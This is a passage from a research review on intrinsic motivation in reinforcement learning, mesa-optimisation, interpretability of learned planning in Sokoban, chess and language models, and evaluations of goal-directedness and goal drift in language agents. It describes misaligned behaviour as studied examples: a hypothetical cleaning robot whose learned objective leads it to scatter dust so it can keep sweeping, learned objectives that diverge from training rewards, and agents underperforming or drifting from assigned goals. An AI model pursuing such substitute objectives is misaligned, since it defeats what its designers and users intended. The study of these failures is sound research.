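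Burda and colleagues also removed the game's reward and trained agents on the random-network bonus alone. These agents consistently found more than half of the rooms, and one run found 21. Four of the five runs scored 6,700 at some point, although the agents never received the points as reward. They scored because reaching new rooms required keys to open doors. Their scores later fell because picking up an object earned almost no bonus once it had become familiar, so the agents had no reason to do it again.

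Researchers still use the bonus for this game. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024), which is about how agents lose skills when they learn new ones, adds random network distillation to PPO so that its agents will explore.

### Does Go-Explore use an intrinsic reward?

The much higher scores came from Go-Explore, the method introduced in *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020). The paper suggests that earlier agents failed because they forgot how to reach promising places, or because their own exploratory moves stopped them from getting back there. Go-Explore shrinks each screen to a coarse image, treats all screens with the same coarse image as one cell, and keeps an archive of the best route found to each cell. It repeatedly picks a cell, restores the saved game at that point, makes random moves from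 there, and adds any new cells to the archive. It then uses the best routes as demonstrations to train a policy that can cope with random disturbances. For the highest score, the researchers defined the cells by features they knew to matter, such as the room number and the keys held.

Novelty guides this search because it determines what enters the archive. In the version that restores saved games, however, it is not an intrinsic reward, because no network learns from it during exploration. The moves are all random, and the preference for new places comes from the program that chooses where to restart.

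Ecoffet and colleagues compared Go-Explore with an agent that received a count-based bonus, using a simulated robot arm that had to pick up an object and put it on a particular shelf. The arm earned task reward only if it succeeded. The bonus used the same cells as Go-Explore, so both methods had the same definition of a new situation. After a billion frames, 50 times as many as Go-Explore needed for exploring, the bonus agent had not found a single task reward. It never learned to grasp the object reliably, even though it also earned a bonus for touching it. Go-Explore found ways to reach all four shelves, and its advantage came from storing progress and returning to it. Restoring a saved state is a large advantage that a robot in a real kitchen would not have.

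Go-Explore returns to an unfinished route after every failure because it keeps an archive, which is more like the progress log in the Codex run than like curiosity.

### When a designer should reward something else

So far the bonus has been a researcher's trick for getting a learner to the task reward. In the outer search that Singh and colleagues propose, the designer chooses the whole reward function for its effect on fitness:

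r* = arg max E[ F(h) ]

Here h is the whole history that an agent produces when it learns with reward function r in a randomly chosen environment, and F(h) is the fitness of that history. One candidate for r is F turned into a reward. The search includes this candidate, so the best reward function must do at least as well, but it is not obvious that any other could do better.

Their foraging experiment shows that one can. An agent lives for 10,000 steps on a small grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor, and when the agent eats it, another appears at the end of one of the other two. The agent can see a worm only from the same cell. Fitness is the number of worms eaten. The agent learns a model of its world and plans with it at every step, but the model is wrongly based on the current observation alone, so the agent cannot plan around which corridors it has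 just checked.

The candidate rewards combined two terms:

reward = β₁ × (1 if the agent has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same place. The second term is 0 for repeating an action immediately, 0.5 after two steps and 0.9 after ten. Averaged over 200 environments, the results were as follows.

| Reward function | β₁ (eating) | β₂ (doing something not done recently) | Worms eaten |
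|---|---|---|---|
| None (random moves) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Fitness only | 1 | 0 | 1.09 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The agent rewarded for exactly what its designer cared about did far worse than one moving at random. Its model kept predicting food where it had eaten before, and the agent got stuck. The best reward function put most of its weight on variety, which the designer did not value in itself, and this made the agent search the corridors systematically throughout its life.

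In another of their experiments, boxes contained no food for the first 10,000 steps of an agent's life and always contained food after that. The best of 54,000 reward functions gave a hungry agent a slightly smaller penalty when a box was half open. Agents with this reward spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes, so they had already learned to go to the boxes when the food arrived.

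Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, attribute these results to the agents' limits. They used the same corridors, but let the agent see the worm and varied how many steps ahead it could plan. An agent that cannot plan moves at random whatever its reward. In this grid, an agent that can plan eight steps ahead can always find a route to the worm, and no other reward improves on the plain reward for eating. The reward for variety helped only when the agent could plan, but sometimes not far enough to reach the food. They conjecture that designers never gain by giving an unbounded agent a reward different from their own.

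This is the clearest evidence that optimisation under constraint can itself produce intrinsic motivation. For a learner with limited foresight or memory, an outer search for fitness selected a reward for novelty that the fitness measure did not contain. But the researchers had included a novelty term among the candidates, so the search only had to determine whether to reward novelty and by how much. The search was also more or less exhaustive, which *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* notes is impractical on a larger scale. Later work, such as *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010), replaced the search with gradient methods that adjust the reward while the agent is learning.

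Optimisation by selection can produce directed behaviour even when the agent has no reward of any kind. In *Artificial Id*, Shkolnikov (2026) used controllers with only 20 adjustable numbers to run a simulated bacterium. Each controller had a limited time, which ran down twenty times more slowly near food. When a controller's time ran out, a mutated copy of one that was still running replaced it. No controller received a score or had access to its remaining time. In one of the worlds, the share of time spent near food rose from 3.4% to at least 68%. Shkolnikov presents this as a drive that emerges without a behavioural objective, but accepts that survival acts as a fitness criterion for the population.

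### The case that intrinsic motivation comes first

In all of these experiments, intrinsic reward serves some other end. Rubén Moreno-Bote, a neuroscientist in Barcelona, and several collaborators argue that this is the wrong way round. According to their maximum occupancy principle, an agent's basic objective is to go through as wide a variety of actions and states as it can, and food or money matters only because it lets the agent continue. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, define the value of a state as

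V(s) = E[ Σ γᵗ ( αH(A | sₜ) + βH(S′ | sₜ, aₜ) ) ]

The first entropy measures how varied the agent's actions are, the second measures how unpredictable their results are, and α and β set the weight of each. The formula contains no task reward. A dead agent can only do nothing, so its entropy is zero forever.

That is enough to produce behaviour that looks purposeful. Suppose an agent has nine possible moves, with γ = 0.9, α = 1 and β = 0. Choosing freely among nine moves is worth ln 9, or about 2.2, at each step, and doing so forever is worth about 22. Suppose also that the agent has energy for three more steps and food is three steps away along a single path. If it wanders freely and then starves, it collects about 6. If it goes straight to the food, it collects nothing for three steps, but its future after that is worth 0.9³ × 22, or about 16, assuming one meal lasts forever. The agent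 will almost certainly head for the food, although its objective contains no term for food.

The simulations support this. In a world of four rooms with food in the corners, the agent stored energy, visited every room, and went directly to food when its energy was low. A simulated mouse led a cat around an obstacle to leave the food unguarded, going clockwise about as often as anticlockwise. A four-legged robot learned to walk, jump and spin, but went straight to food first if it started far away from it.

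For each of the last two tasks, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also trained an agent that earned a reward of 1 for every step it stayed alive. They gave it enough random moves that its average lifetime matched the first agent's. The reward-driven mouse circled clockwise 90% of the time, and the reward-driven robot often stood still. But both survived, so they too kept dealing with threats to their existence. The comparison is good evidence that the occupancy objective produces variety, but it gives no reason to think that an agent needs this objective to stay on course, since an ordinary reward for survival was enough.

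The direction of the behaviour also depends heavily on the limits the designers chose. *Controlled maximal variability along with reliable performance in recurrent neural networks* (Mastrogiuseppe and Moreno-Bote, 2024) applies the principle to a network of 100 artificial neurons. A controller injected currents that were as varied as possible, but certain patterns of activity counted as death. The choice of those patterns could confine the activity of two neurons to a region with a particular shape, so that the network traced out a symbol. Changing the forbidden region produced a different symbol under the same objective.

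*How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* (Moreno-Bote, Haefner and colleagues, 2026) adds a philosophical argument for a single permanent objective. If each of an animal's goals is explained by another goal, the explanations never end. The paper proposes that a permanent objective, to occupy more possibilities, stops this regress. Thirst sends the animal to a well and disappears when it drinks, but the permanent objective remains and gives rise to the next need. The paper also cites rats that prefer exploring a maze to staying in a cage with free food, and monkeys that give up rewards for information they cannot use.

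The animal evidence is a real difficulty for the view that all behaviour aims at food and other material rewards. The regress argument is weaker. Explanations in terms of goals do have to stop somewhere, but they could equally stop at a fixed reward for survival, or at the process that installed the reward, as they do for Singh and colleagues. Even if the argument is right about animals, it implies that commitment to any one task is temporary by design.

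Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, offers another account of where objectives come from. The agent chooses a goal, rewards itself for reaching it, and then chooses another. It prefers goals with a high expected prediction error, which works out as

U = V − V̂

where V is the value the agent would actually obtain by pursuing the goal and V̂ is its present estimate of that value. Suppose that an agent with γ = 0.9 would reach a new goal in three steps, which makes V about 0.73, but its estimate is only 0.1. Then U is 0.63. For a goal that it has already mastered, the estimate is correct and U is zero. The agent therefore picks the new goal, and loses interest once it has learned what reaching it is worth.

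This proposal is more directly connected to persistence than the occupancy principle is. Because the agent chooses a goal and pursues it in separate stages, it can keep working on a poorly chosen goal. Gershman notes that humans do this too, and that it may be useful when many goals compete, computation is scarce or rewards are rare. On this account, the agent persists because it does not reconsider its goal at every step. A designer still has to choose the rule for choosing goals, however. Gershman recommends expected prediction error because it meets certain criteria, such as being hard for the agent to satisfy by deceiving itself.

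### How intrinsic rewards fail

Intrinsic rewards can keep an agent at one activity, but the activity is often useless. Belikov describes an agent that maximises empowerment and finds a switch with many settings. Because the switch gives the agent control over many different results, the agent may never leave it, which Belikov calls "camping on a toy". An agent rewarded for information about the state of the world could similarly get stuck throwing a die, because each throw supplies as much new information as the last.

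Two agents can fall into the same trap together. If one sends random messages and the other always gives the same reply to a given message, the sender has complete control over what it hears next. Both can earn the maximum reward for exchanging useless messages.

Empowerment can also miss control that takes more than one step. In Belikov's example, the agent makes two choices, each 0 or 1, and then sees a 1 if they differ and a 0 if they match. The first choice has no visible effect, and if the agent has forgotten it, the second gives no information about the result. One-step empowerment is therefore zero at both points, even though the two choices together determine the result.

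Belikov doubts that a better formula can solve the camping problem and proposes changing the environment instead. If every action uses energy, and an agent with little energy loses precise control of its movements, staying at the switch will eventually lower its empowerment. It would have to leave, find food and come back. This proposal has not yet been tested, but the four-room simulations already used a similar energy limit. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also added a room where moves had random results. Agents that valued unpredictable outcomes spent more time there, but less if they had a longer horizon, because they could not count on reaching food from inside the room.

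### Carrying out a task already learned

An agent may need an intrinsic reward to learn a long task but not to carry it out. The random network distillation bonus, like the reward in the choice between A and B, affects the policy only through training updates, so programmers can switch it off after training without changing how the policy plays.

A trained Go-Explore agent can play for a long time without any bonus. The test software normally stops the trained policies for Montezuma's Revenge at a time limit. When Ecoffet and colleagues removed the limit, one agent frequently passed 40 million points after the equivalent of about 58 hours of continuous play. By then it was using neither the archive nor a reward for novelty. The game repeats similar levels, so the play was much less varied than its length suggests, but people might well attribute such persistence to determination.

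A novelty bonus also did little for the part of the game that most needs planning ahead. To finish the first level, a player must get through two final doors. The level has six doors but only four keys, and each key works once, so the player has to leave two easier doors shut and give up the immediate reward for opening them. Burda and colleagues found that their agent hardly ever did this, because the bonus for saving keys was too small. They improved scores greatly by raising the discount factor for the game's own reward from 0.99 to 0.999, which increases the weight of a reward 500 steps away from 0.7% of its full value to 61%. Raising the discount factor for the bonus as well made the scores worse.

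Intrinsic reward is most useful when a learner has not yet found what earns the task reward, or when there is no fixed task and the aim is to keep acquiring skills. Developers of language agents have an advantage over researchers who worked on early game-playing agents, because a model trained on vast amounts of human writing will often produce a useful first step without any bonus. This would help explain how language agents can learn long tasks from rewards for finished work. If a task is so hard that the model never succeeds, it again has no task reward to learn from.

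The foraging agent is an exception to the claim that a finished agent can do without its bonus. It uses its reward function whenever it plans, so removing the reward for variety would leave it stuck again, however long it had lived. But it depends on that reward only because it cannot remember where it has looked. Sorg and colleagues compared it with an agent that tracked which corridors it had checked since its last meal and planned accordingly. Rewarded only for eating, that agent ate 0.115 worms per step, while the one with the bonus ate 0.075. A progress log can give a language agent the same kind of memory by recording what it has already tried.

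## Evidence from inside networks: learned planning and mesa-optimisation

Wu and colleagues could not tell from behaviour alone whether their outcome-trained networks searched through sequences of tool calls or relied on learned shortcuts. The difference matters because a search needs a standard for preferring one option to another, and that standard is the obvious place to look for a goal of the system's own. A network that learned only shortcuts may have no such goal.

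### Search and stored responses

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term mesa-optimiser for a trained policy that itself searches according to an objective represented inside it. The definition concerns internal structure, not results. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser, because the designer did the searching and the cap does none.

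When training produces a network that is itself an optimiser, two optimisers are involved. The base optimiser, usually gradient descent, adjusts the network to do well on the base objective, such as expected reward. The trained network, called the mesa-optimiser, chooses its outputs by its own criterion, the mesa-objective. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish both from the behavioural objective, which an ideal observer would infer from the system's behaviour. Even a bottle cap can be assigned the behavioural objective of behaving like a bottle cap, so having such an objective is little evidence that a system is an optimiser.

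The corridor shows how a mesa-optimiser differs from a policy of stored responses. The stored policy looks up each move in the table, while a mesa-optimiser would work out the best move each time from the positions of the rewards. In the original corridor the two would behave identically, even after a gust of wind. If the 10 moved to the other end, only the mesa-optimiser would turn left. If the corridor were longer, the table would have no entries for the new cells, but the mesa-optimiser could still find a route.

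The two should therefore diverge in situations that training did not cover. But competent pursuit of the wrong target, as in CoinRun, does not prove that a policy searches, because simply reacting to the screen could produce the same behaviour. Better evidence would be a network that represents its future moves before making them and acts differently when researchers alter those representations.

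### When training should favour search

Hubinger and colleagues expect varied tasks to favour search, and give a simple model of why. They measure optimisation in bits, where one bit halves the set of remaining options. Suppose a task comes in N varieties that each need a different policy, and training has P bits to spend. Building a network that can do x bits of search for itself costs f(x), and training spreads the remainder over the N varieties as stored tuning. Each variety then gets

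(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose P = 100 and f(x) = x². With two varieties, the best x is 1, and stored tuning supplies 49.5 of the 50.5 bits. With ten varieties, the best x is 5, and search supplies 5 of the 12.5 bits. With twenty, search supplies all the bits. This choice of f is only an illustration, but the direction of the effect holds more generally, because the bits from search apply to every variety, while the bits from tuning are divided among them.

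A preference for compact solutions also favours learned search, since a list of every turn through a long maze can take more space than a general method for solving mazes. But a penalty on computing time favours stored responses, which are faster, so different constraints on the same task can push training towards different mechanisms. Gradient descent may also be unable to find a search algorithm, because it moves by small improvements and half of a search algorithm may not improve performance at all.

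The mesa-objective may differ from the base objective because a substitute can earn the same reward in training, as happened in CoinRun with goal misgeneralisation. The substitute may also be easier to compute. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a child who cares only about spreading its genes. The child must work out that stubbing a toe would slightly lower its chances of reproducing twenty years later, which takes much more computation than caring about pain directly.

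Some of these substitutes would make a system persistent in a way nobody intended. In another of their examples, a cleaning robot has the mesa-objective of sweeping dusty floors as many times as possible. It cleans well in training. If it later gets the chance, it will scatter the dust back onto the floor and keep sweeping indefinitely.

All this was theory in 2019. Hubinger and colleagues expected mesa-optimisation mainly in more advanced systems, and pointed out that nobody had a general, precise definition of an optimiser to test systems against.

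### Plans in a Sokoban network

The best evidence since then comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes cannot be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable many moves before this becomes obvious. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays on an 8 × 8 grid with four boxes and four targets. The agent had no built-in simulator of the game or planning routine.

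The agent's network has three layers with memory. Each layer keeps 32 numbers, or activations, for every square of the board, and updates them from that square and its neighbours. The network runs through all three layers three times before each move, and each run is called a tick. Training lasted 250 million moves.

Bush and colleagues first looked for plans with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a fact from a network's activations. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. For both, "never" was also a possible prediction. A probe that used only a square's own 32 activations had 160 adjustable numbers, too few to work out a solution by itself, but it still did far better than a similar probe that received the picture of the board.

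When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, they usually formed routes from boxes to targets. Over successive ticks, several routes grew at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. This resembles a parallel form of bidirectional search, which can greatly reduce the number of possibilities to search. If each step offers three choices, there are 59,049 possible ten-step routes, but only 486 five-step half-routes from the two ends combined. In some examples, the network formed a direct route, then replaced it with a longer one because the first was blocked.

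The agent's plans improved when it had more time to compute. The researchers made the agent stand still for the first five moves of a level, which gave its network 15 extra ticks. Over these ticks, the decoded plan came to match the agent's later behaviour better. Early in training, the extra time began to help the agent solve more levels around when its plans became readable.

In the most important test, the researchers tried to change the agent's plans. In 200 specially made levels, the agent could take either a short route or a long one, and in another 200 it could push a box along either a short route or a long one. It normally chose the short route. The researchers added the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short route, and a pattern for the desired direction at the start of the long route. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

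| Layer changed | Agent takes long route | Same, with random patterns | Box takes long route | Same, with random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is strong evidence that the agent acts on the plans. The evidence that it evaluates them is weaker because it consists of selected examples. Bush and colleagues also show the agent planning in levels where walls appear and disappear, which is similar to the disturbances that persistent behaviour has to withstand.

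### How the plans form and fail

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, analysed another network of the same design and found that they could read its plans without probes. Each layer has 32 channels, each a map of the whole board with one activation per square, and many of these channels represent movement in one direction. A high value on a square in a "box right" channel means that the agent will push a box right from that square. Separate long-term channels store the later move when two boxes must cross the same square in different directions.

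The weights between channels build the route. One set extends it in a straight line, one square at a time, and a weaker set adds turns. Walls produce negative values, and the same weights carry these back along the route, so a dead end weakens the path that led to it and another path can replace it. When the researchers changed the negative values at a wall to positive ones in one level, the network planned a route through the wall. If two good routes remain, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one is left.

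They also tested whether the network relies on stored plans from one move to the next. At each move they erased the remembered values in certain channels and let the network recompute them from the current board. Erasing the 59 channels that carry routes cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 cut it by 10.5%, whereas erasing 37 randomly chosen route channels cut it by 41.3%. Unlike the CoinRun agents, which stored nothing, this network does carry direction across steps. It carries that direction as a route, however, and erasing a route is not the same as erasing the outcome it leads to.

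Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that they have found an agentic mesa-optimiser, with a learned standard of value that differs from its training reward. The reward was +10 for finishing a level, +1 for putting a box on a target, −1 for taking one off, and −0.1 for every step. The strength of a route in the network does not reflect the penalty per step. The agent still tends to choose short routes, because routes grow only a few squares per tick and a short one usually connects first. The researchers exploited this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. Its apparent dislike of wasted moves is therefore a by-product of how the network builds routes.

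Their conclusion is reasonable if activation spreading from boxes and targets counts as a search and the positive values around targets count as an objective. But the objective is narrow. It lies in weights that recognise target squares and extend routes across Sokoban boards, and nobody has shown that the network can use the same mechanism to plan for anything else.

### Look-ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with an explicit search through possible moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search. The network takes in one position and gives a probability for each legal move, and it still reaches a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess. It learned by imitating the results of an earlier version's searches, not from reward.

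The researchers started from 900,000 puzzles and kept 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker one did not. For each puzzle, they altered the board slightly so that the network preferred a different move. They then ran the network on the original board but replaced its activations at one square in one layer with those from the altered board. The effect was unusually large at the square where the player's second move would land, after the opponent's reply. Replacing the activations there in the tenth layer lowered the right move's chances by the equivalent of a fall from 50% to 13%.

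They also found that one attention head, a component that passes information between squares, often carried the information from that future square back to the square of the immediate move. Setting a single connection in this head to zero, out of about 1.5 million, had a comparable effect in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A probe predicted the future move with 92% accuracy, against 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

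Jenner and colleagues traced only one line of play per puzzle, so they did not show that the network compares alternatives, as a search must. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports evidence that it processes several lines, and information up to seven moves ahead, although this varies greatly with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the analysis on puzzles whose solutions the network "forgets", and concludes that learned priors override the look-ahead. A network can therefore contain a search-like process and still sometimes choose its move from stored responses.

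The chess network also shows that a system can plan without any lasting commitment. It processes every position from scratch, so if it follows the same plan for several moves, it must have found that plan again each time.

### An objective that is not about the world

Some researchers use "mesa-optimisation" for something much less like having a goal. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to predict the next item in sequences of numbers from simulated systems. They found that the trained networks fit a small model to each sequence as they process it, in steps that resemble gradient descent, although the networks' weights stay fixed.

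In the simplest case, the small model is one number Φ, and its prediction is Φ times the latest item. The mesa-objective is the squared error on the items so far:

L(Φ) = ½ Σ (next item − Φ × current item)²

For the sequence 1, 2, 4, 8, starting from Φ = 0, the slope of the error is −(1×2 + 2×4 + 4×8) = −42. A step with a learning rate of 0.04 therefore raises Φ to 1.68 and the prediction for the next item to 13.4. A second step raises Φ to 1.95 and the prediction to 15.6. The best value of Φ is 2, which predicts 16.

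*On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that, under a certain condition on the data, training leads a one-layer linear transformer to perform one such step. It also proves that the data must meet a stricter condition for the trained model to recover their true pattern.

This fits Hubinger and colleagues' definition fairly well, since the network improves an inner model according to an inner objective. But that objective is to fit numbers the network has already received. The network does not choose its predictions to influence later numbers, and the simulated systems would produce the same sequence whatever it predicted. It therefore has no outcome in the world to pursue, or to resume pursuing after a setback. Taufeeque and colleagues likewise say that this result "doesn't constitute agentic behavior".

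### What competence at many goals requires

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must encode a predictive model of its environment, however the agent was built. The model consists of transition probabilities, the chances that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

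The proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that its rules never change, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that it observes everything. The agent receives a goal as input, such as reaching one state and then another, or doing either of two things. The number of sub-goals in sequence is the goal's depth. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Its choices then determine an estimate of each transition probability whose error is at most

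√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Long horizons can make up for frequent failure. For a transition with P = 0.5, a perfect agent at depth 51 gives an estimate within 0.1, while an agent that succeeds half as often as a perfect one gives an estimate within about 0.07 at depth 201.

The experimenter offers the agent a choice between two goals and sees which it pursues. Suppose a lever works 70% of the time. The experimenter asks the agent to make it work either at most k times in ten pulls or more than k times, and to signal its choice with its first action. A good agent will choose "more than k" when k is 6 and "at most k" when k is 7. From the point at which it switches, even someone who cannot look inside the agent can infer that the probability is near 0.7.

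Short-sighted agents are an exception. If an agent only ever has to reach a goal on its next step, even perfect choices reveal nothing useful about the probabilities. The agent only has to pick whichever of two actions is more likely to succeed, and it makes the same choice whether their chances are 90% and 10% or 51% and 50%.

Richens and colleagues tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but they still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. This error fell as the agent mastered deeper goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to environments the agent cannot fully observe and shows that goals with only two alternatives are enough.

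The theorem supports the view that long-horizon competence requires knowledge of how the world works, but not the view that it requires a goal of one's own. These agents pursue whichever goal they are given and drop it when they are given another. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem also does not show that an agent uses its model to plan. An enormous table with an entry for every goal and situation would meet the conditions, and the probabilities could be extracted from it with the same questions.

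### Maps and plans in a language model

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for similar contents in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The model had to cross a grid with walls to reach a goal square. At every move it received the whole grid as text, wrote out some reasoning, and named a direction. The researchers trained probes on its activations just before and just after the reasoning. (They also tested its behaviour in ways that belong with other tests of language agents.)

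Before the reasoning, a small neural network used as a probe could label the squares of the grid with about 75% accuracy. A linear probe did much worse, at 39% on 11 × 11 grids. The decoded map located the agent and the goal to within two squares on average, even on the largest grids, but recorded the walls poorly.

| What the probes recovered | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Type of each square | 75% correct | 60% correct |
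| Next move | 41.5% correct | 66.5% correct |
| Distance to the goal, average error | 3.16 steps | 2.67 steps |

After the model had reasoned, the map was harder to decode from its activations, but the next move was easier. The improvement for the next move is less surprising, because by then the model has usually settled on a move in its written reasoning. The decoder for plans had to predict ten moves at once, so it could not use one move to guess the next. It did better with activations from after the reasoning for sequences of up to four moves, and with activations from before the reasoning for sequences of five or more. Even then, it got the first five moves right only 7.3% of the time. That is far above the 0.1% expected from random guessing, but it is a weak sign of a plan compared with the routes found in the Sokoban network.

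Arghal and colleagues also used the maps to test whether the model's mistakes came from a wrong picture of the grid. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. This suggests that some mistakes did, but on an open grid two of the four directions often lead towards the goal, so many wrong moves would fit a slightly wrong map by chance. Overall, about 87% of moves were right on the real grid, compared with 82.5% on the decoded map.

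The researchers tried to change the model's move by replacing its activations with those from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Doing this in one layer never changed the move in 456 attempts, while doing it in all layers at once always did. Replacing every layer's activations is close to showing the model a different grid, so it does not show which activations encode the goal. The probes therefore show that the activations contain information about the goal, but not that the model uses the particular activations they read to choose its move.

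### The missing objective

To isolate a separate objective, researchers would have to find a part of a network that sets which outcome the rest works towards. Changing that part should redirect the system to a new outcome and leave its skill intact. If the objective were also general-purpose, changing the same part should have this effect across many kinds of task.

No study described here has found such a part. Bush and colleagues changed the agent's route to the targets, not its aim of getting boxes onto them. Jenner and colleagues disrupted information about a future move, but the chess network still chose moves by whatever standard it had. In the language model, the probes found where the goal square was, much as they found where the walls were. Altering that information would change what the model takes to be true, but not its aim. That aim was in the prompt, which repeated it at every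 move.

The negative result is limited because researchers have looked closely at only a few narrow systems, none of which worked for hours on a varied task. Hubinger and colleagues argue that search should help most on varied tasks. Their definition also does not require an objective to be general-purpose, so the Sokoban network may already satisfy it.

That network falls between the corridor table and an agent with motives. Training with reward and a fixed budget of computation was enough to produce it, without a curiosity bonus or a planner supplied by its designers. Unlike the table, it contains something that partly serves as a goal, since it builds its plans around the target squares and revises them when they fail. Further probes of the same network cannot settle whether that is enough for wanting.

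## Tests and records of long-running language agents

Most of the evidence about language agents that work for hours on varied tasks comes from their behaviour. A record of success and failure alone provides little information, because an agent that stops early may lack the skill to go on rather than the inclination. Arghal and colleagues point out that a wrong objective, a misread situation and poor planning can also look alike from outside.

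### Using an ability when the task needs it

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate inclination from skill. They define goal-directedness as the "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal", and measure it by

GD = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀)

Here R is the model's average result, R₀ is the result of choosing at random, and R_c is the result the model would get by fully using its skills. Suppose the task is to build a high tower. If random choices give 15 cm, full use of the model's skills would give 17 cm, and the model averages 16 cm, it scores 0.5. A model with poor skills can still score 1 by doing as well as those skills allow.

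In one task, the model had to stack the two tallest blocks from a set of up to five. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading had a random error of about 10%. A careful agent comparing a 10 cm block with a 9.5 cm block would pick the taller about 64% of the time after one reading of each, and about 93% of the time after 16 readings of each. To estimate R_c, the researchers first tested the model on measuring alone, recorded its errors, and simulated the towers it would build with errors of that size.

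Most of the eight models tested, the newest from early 2025, did less well than they could on at least some tasks. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor tower without taking them. The extra length of the text did not explain the drop.

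Disturbances hurt performance less than this lack of care did. In another task, the model had to build two towers of nearly equal height, while the environment replaced one action in five with a random one and often inserted irrelevant Wikipedia passages. No model did this perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did almost as well as their separately measured skills allowed. The researchers also made a 15-block tower collapse partway through and let the model choose whether to start again. Apart from the Gemini models, models with higher goal-directedness scores also rebuilt more.

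The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, so the score seems to reflect a fairly stable property of each model, though that property need not be a motive. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained the models to keep answers short and finish promptly, which would discourage patient measuring. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it performed far below its ability.

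Arghal and colleagues tested the behaviour of GPT-OSS-20B, which they also studied with activation probes. The model chose the best move less often as the grids became larger, the walls denser and the goal more distant. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping its start and goal, made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the layout rather than, for example, favouring one direction. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs.

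The researchers then removed the door, so the key had no use. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. The agents that had learned to open chests in Langosco and colleagues' game also collected useless keys, but their training had made keys valuable. This model's tendency to pick up the key may come from the many games and stories in which keys are worth having. When two routes to the goal were equally short and one contained a useless key, the model collected the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal slightly less often than on matching grids without a key (71.4% against 75.5%), but with about 100 pairs of runs, a gap that small could easily be chance.

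### Keeping to a goal as the run lengthens

The block and grid tasks were short. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents keep an assigned goal over longer runs, of up to about 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). The agent managed a simulated investment fund. Its system prompt, the instructions that come before the conversation, gave it one goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. It then received news stories and emails that favoured a competing goal, such as profit, but contained no instruction to switch.

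Each stock served only one of the two goals, so every purchase showed which goal the agent was following. The drift score measures how much smaller a share of the budget went to the assigned goal than in a run without pressure. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2. With a prompt that only stated the goal, scores after 30 steps ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was low emissions, and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was profit. A prompt that called the assigned goal the agent's "one and only goal" reduced drift sharply.

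In a harder version, the agent was asked to pursue profit first, as a means, and return to cutting emissions once the fund reached a certain size. Drift grew with the length of this first phase, which varied from 2 to 64 steps. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, but in the hardest setting, with 64 steps and added pressure, it failed to sell many of those it already held.

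Arike and colleagues changed the first phase in several ways to find the cause of the drift. When they replaced it with meaningless text of the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instructions was not the main problem. When they kept the portfolio but deleted the conversation, drift no longer increased with the length of the phase. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of strings, although most of the correlations were not statistically significant. They conclude that the agents tended to continue the patterns in their own past actions.

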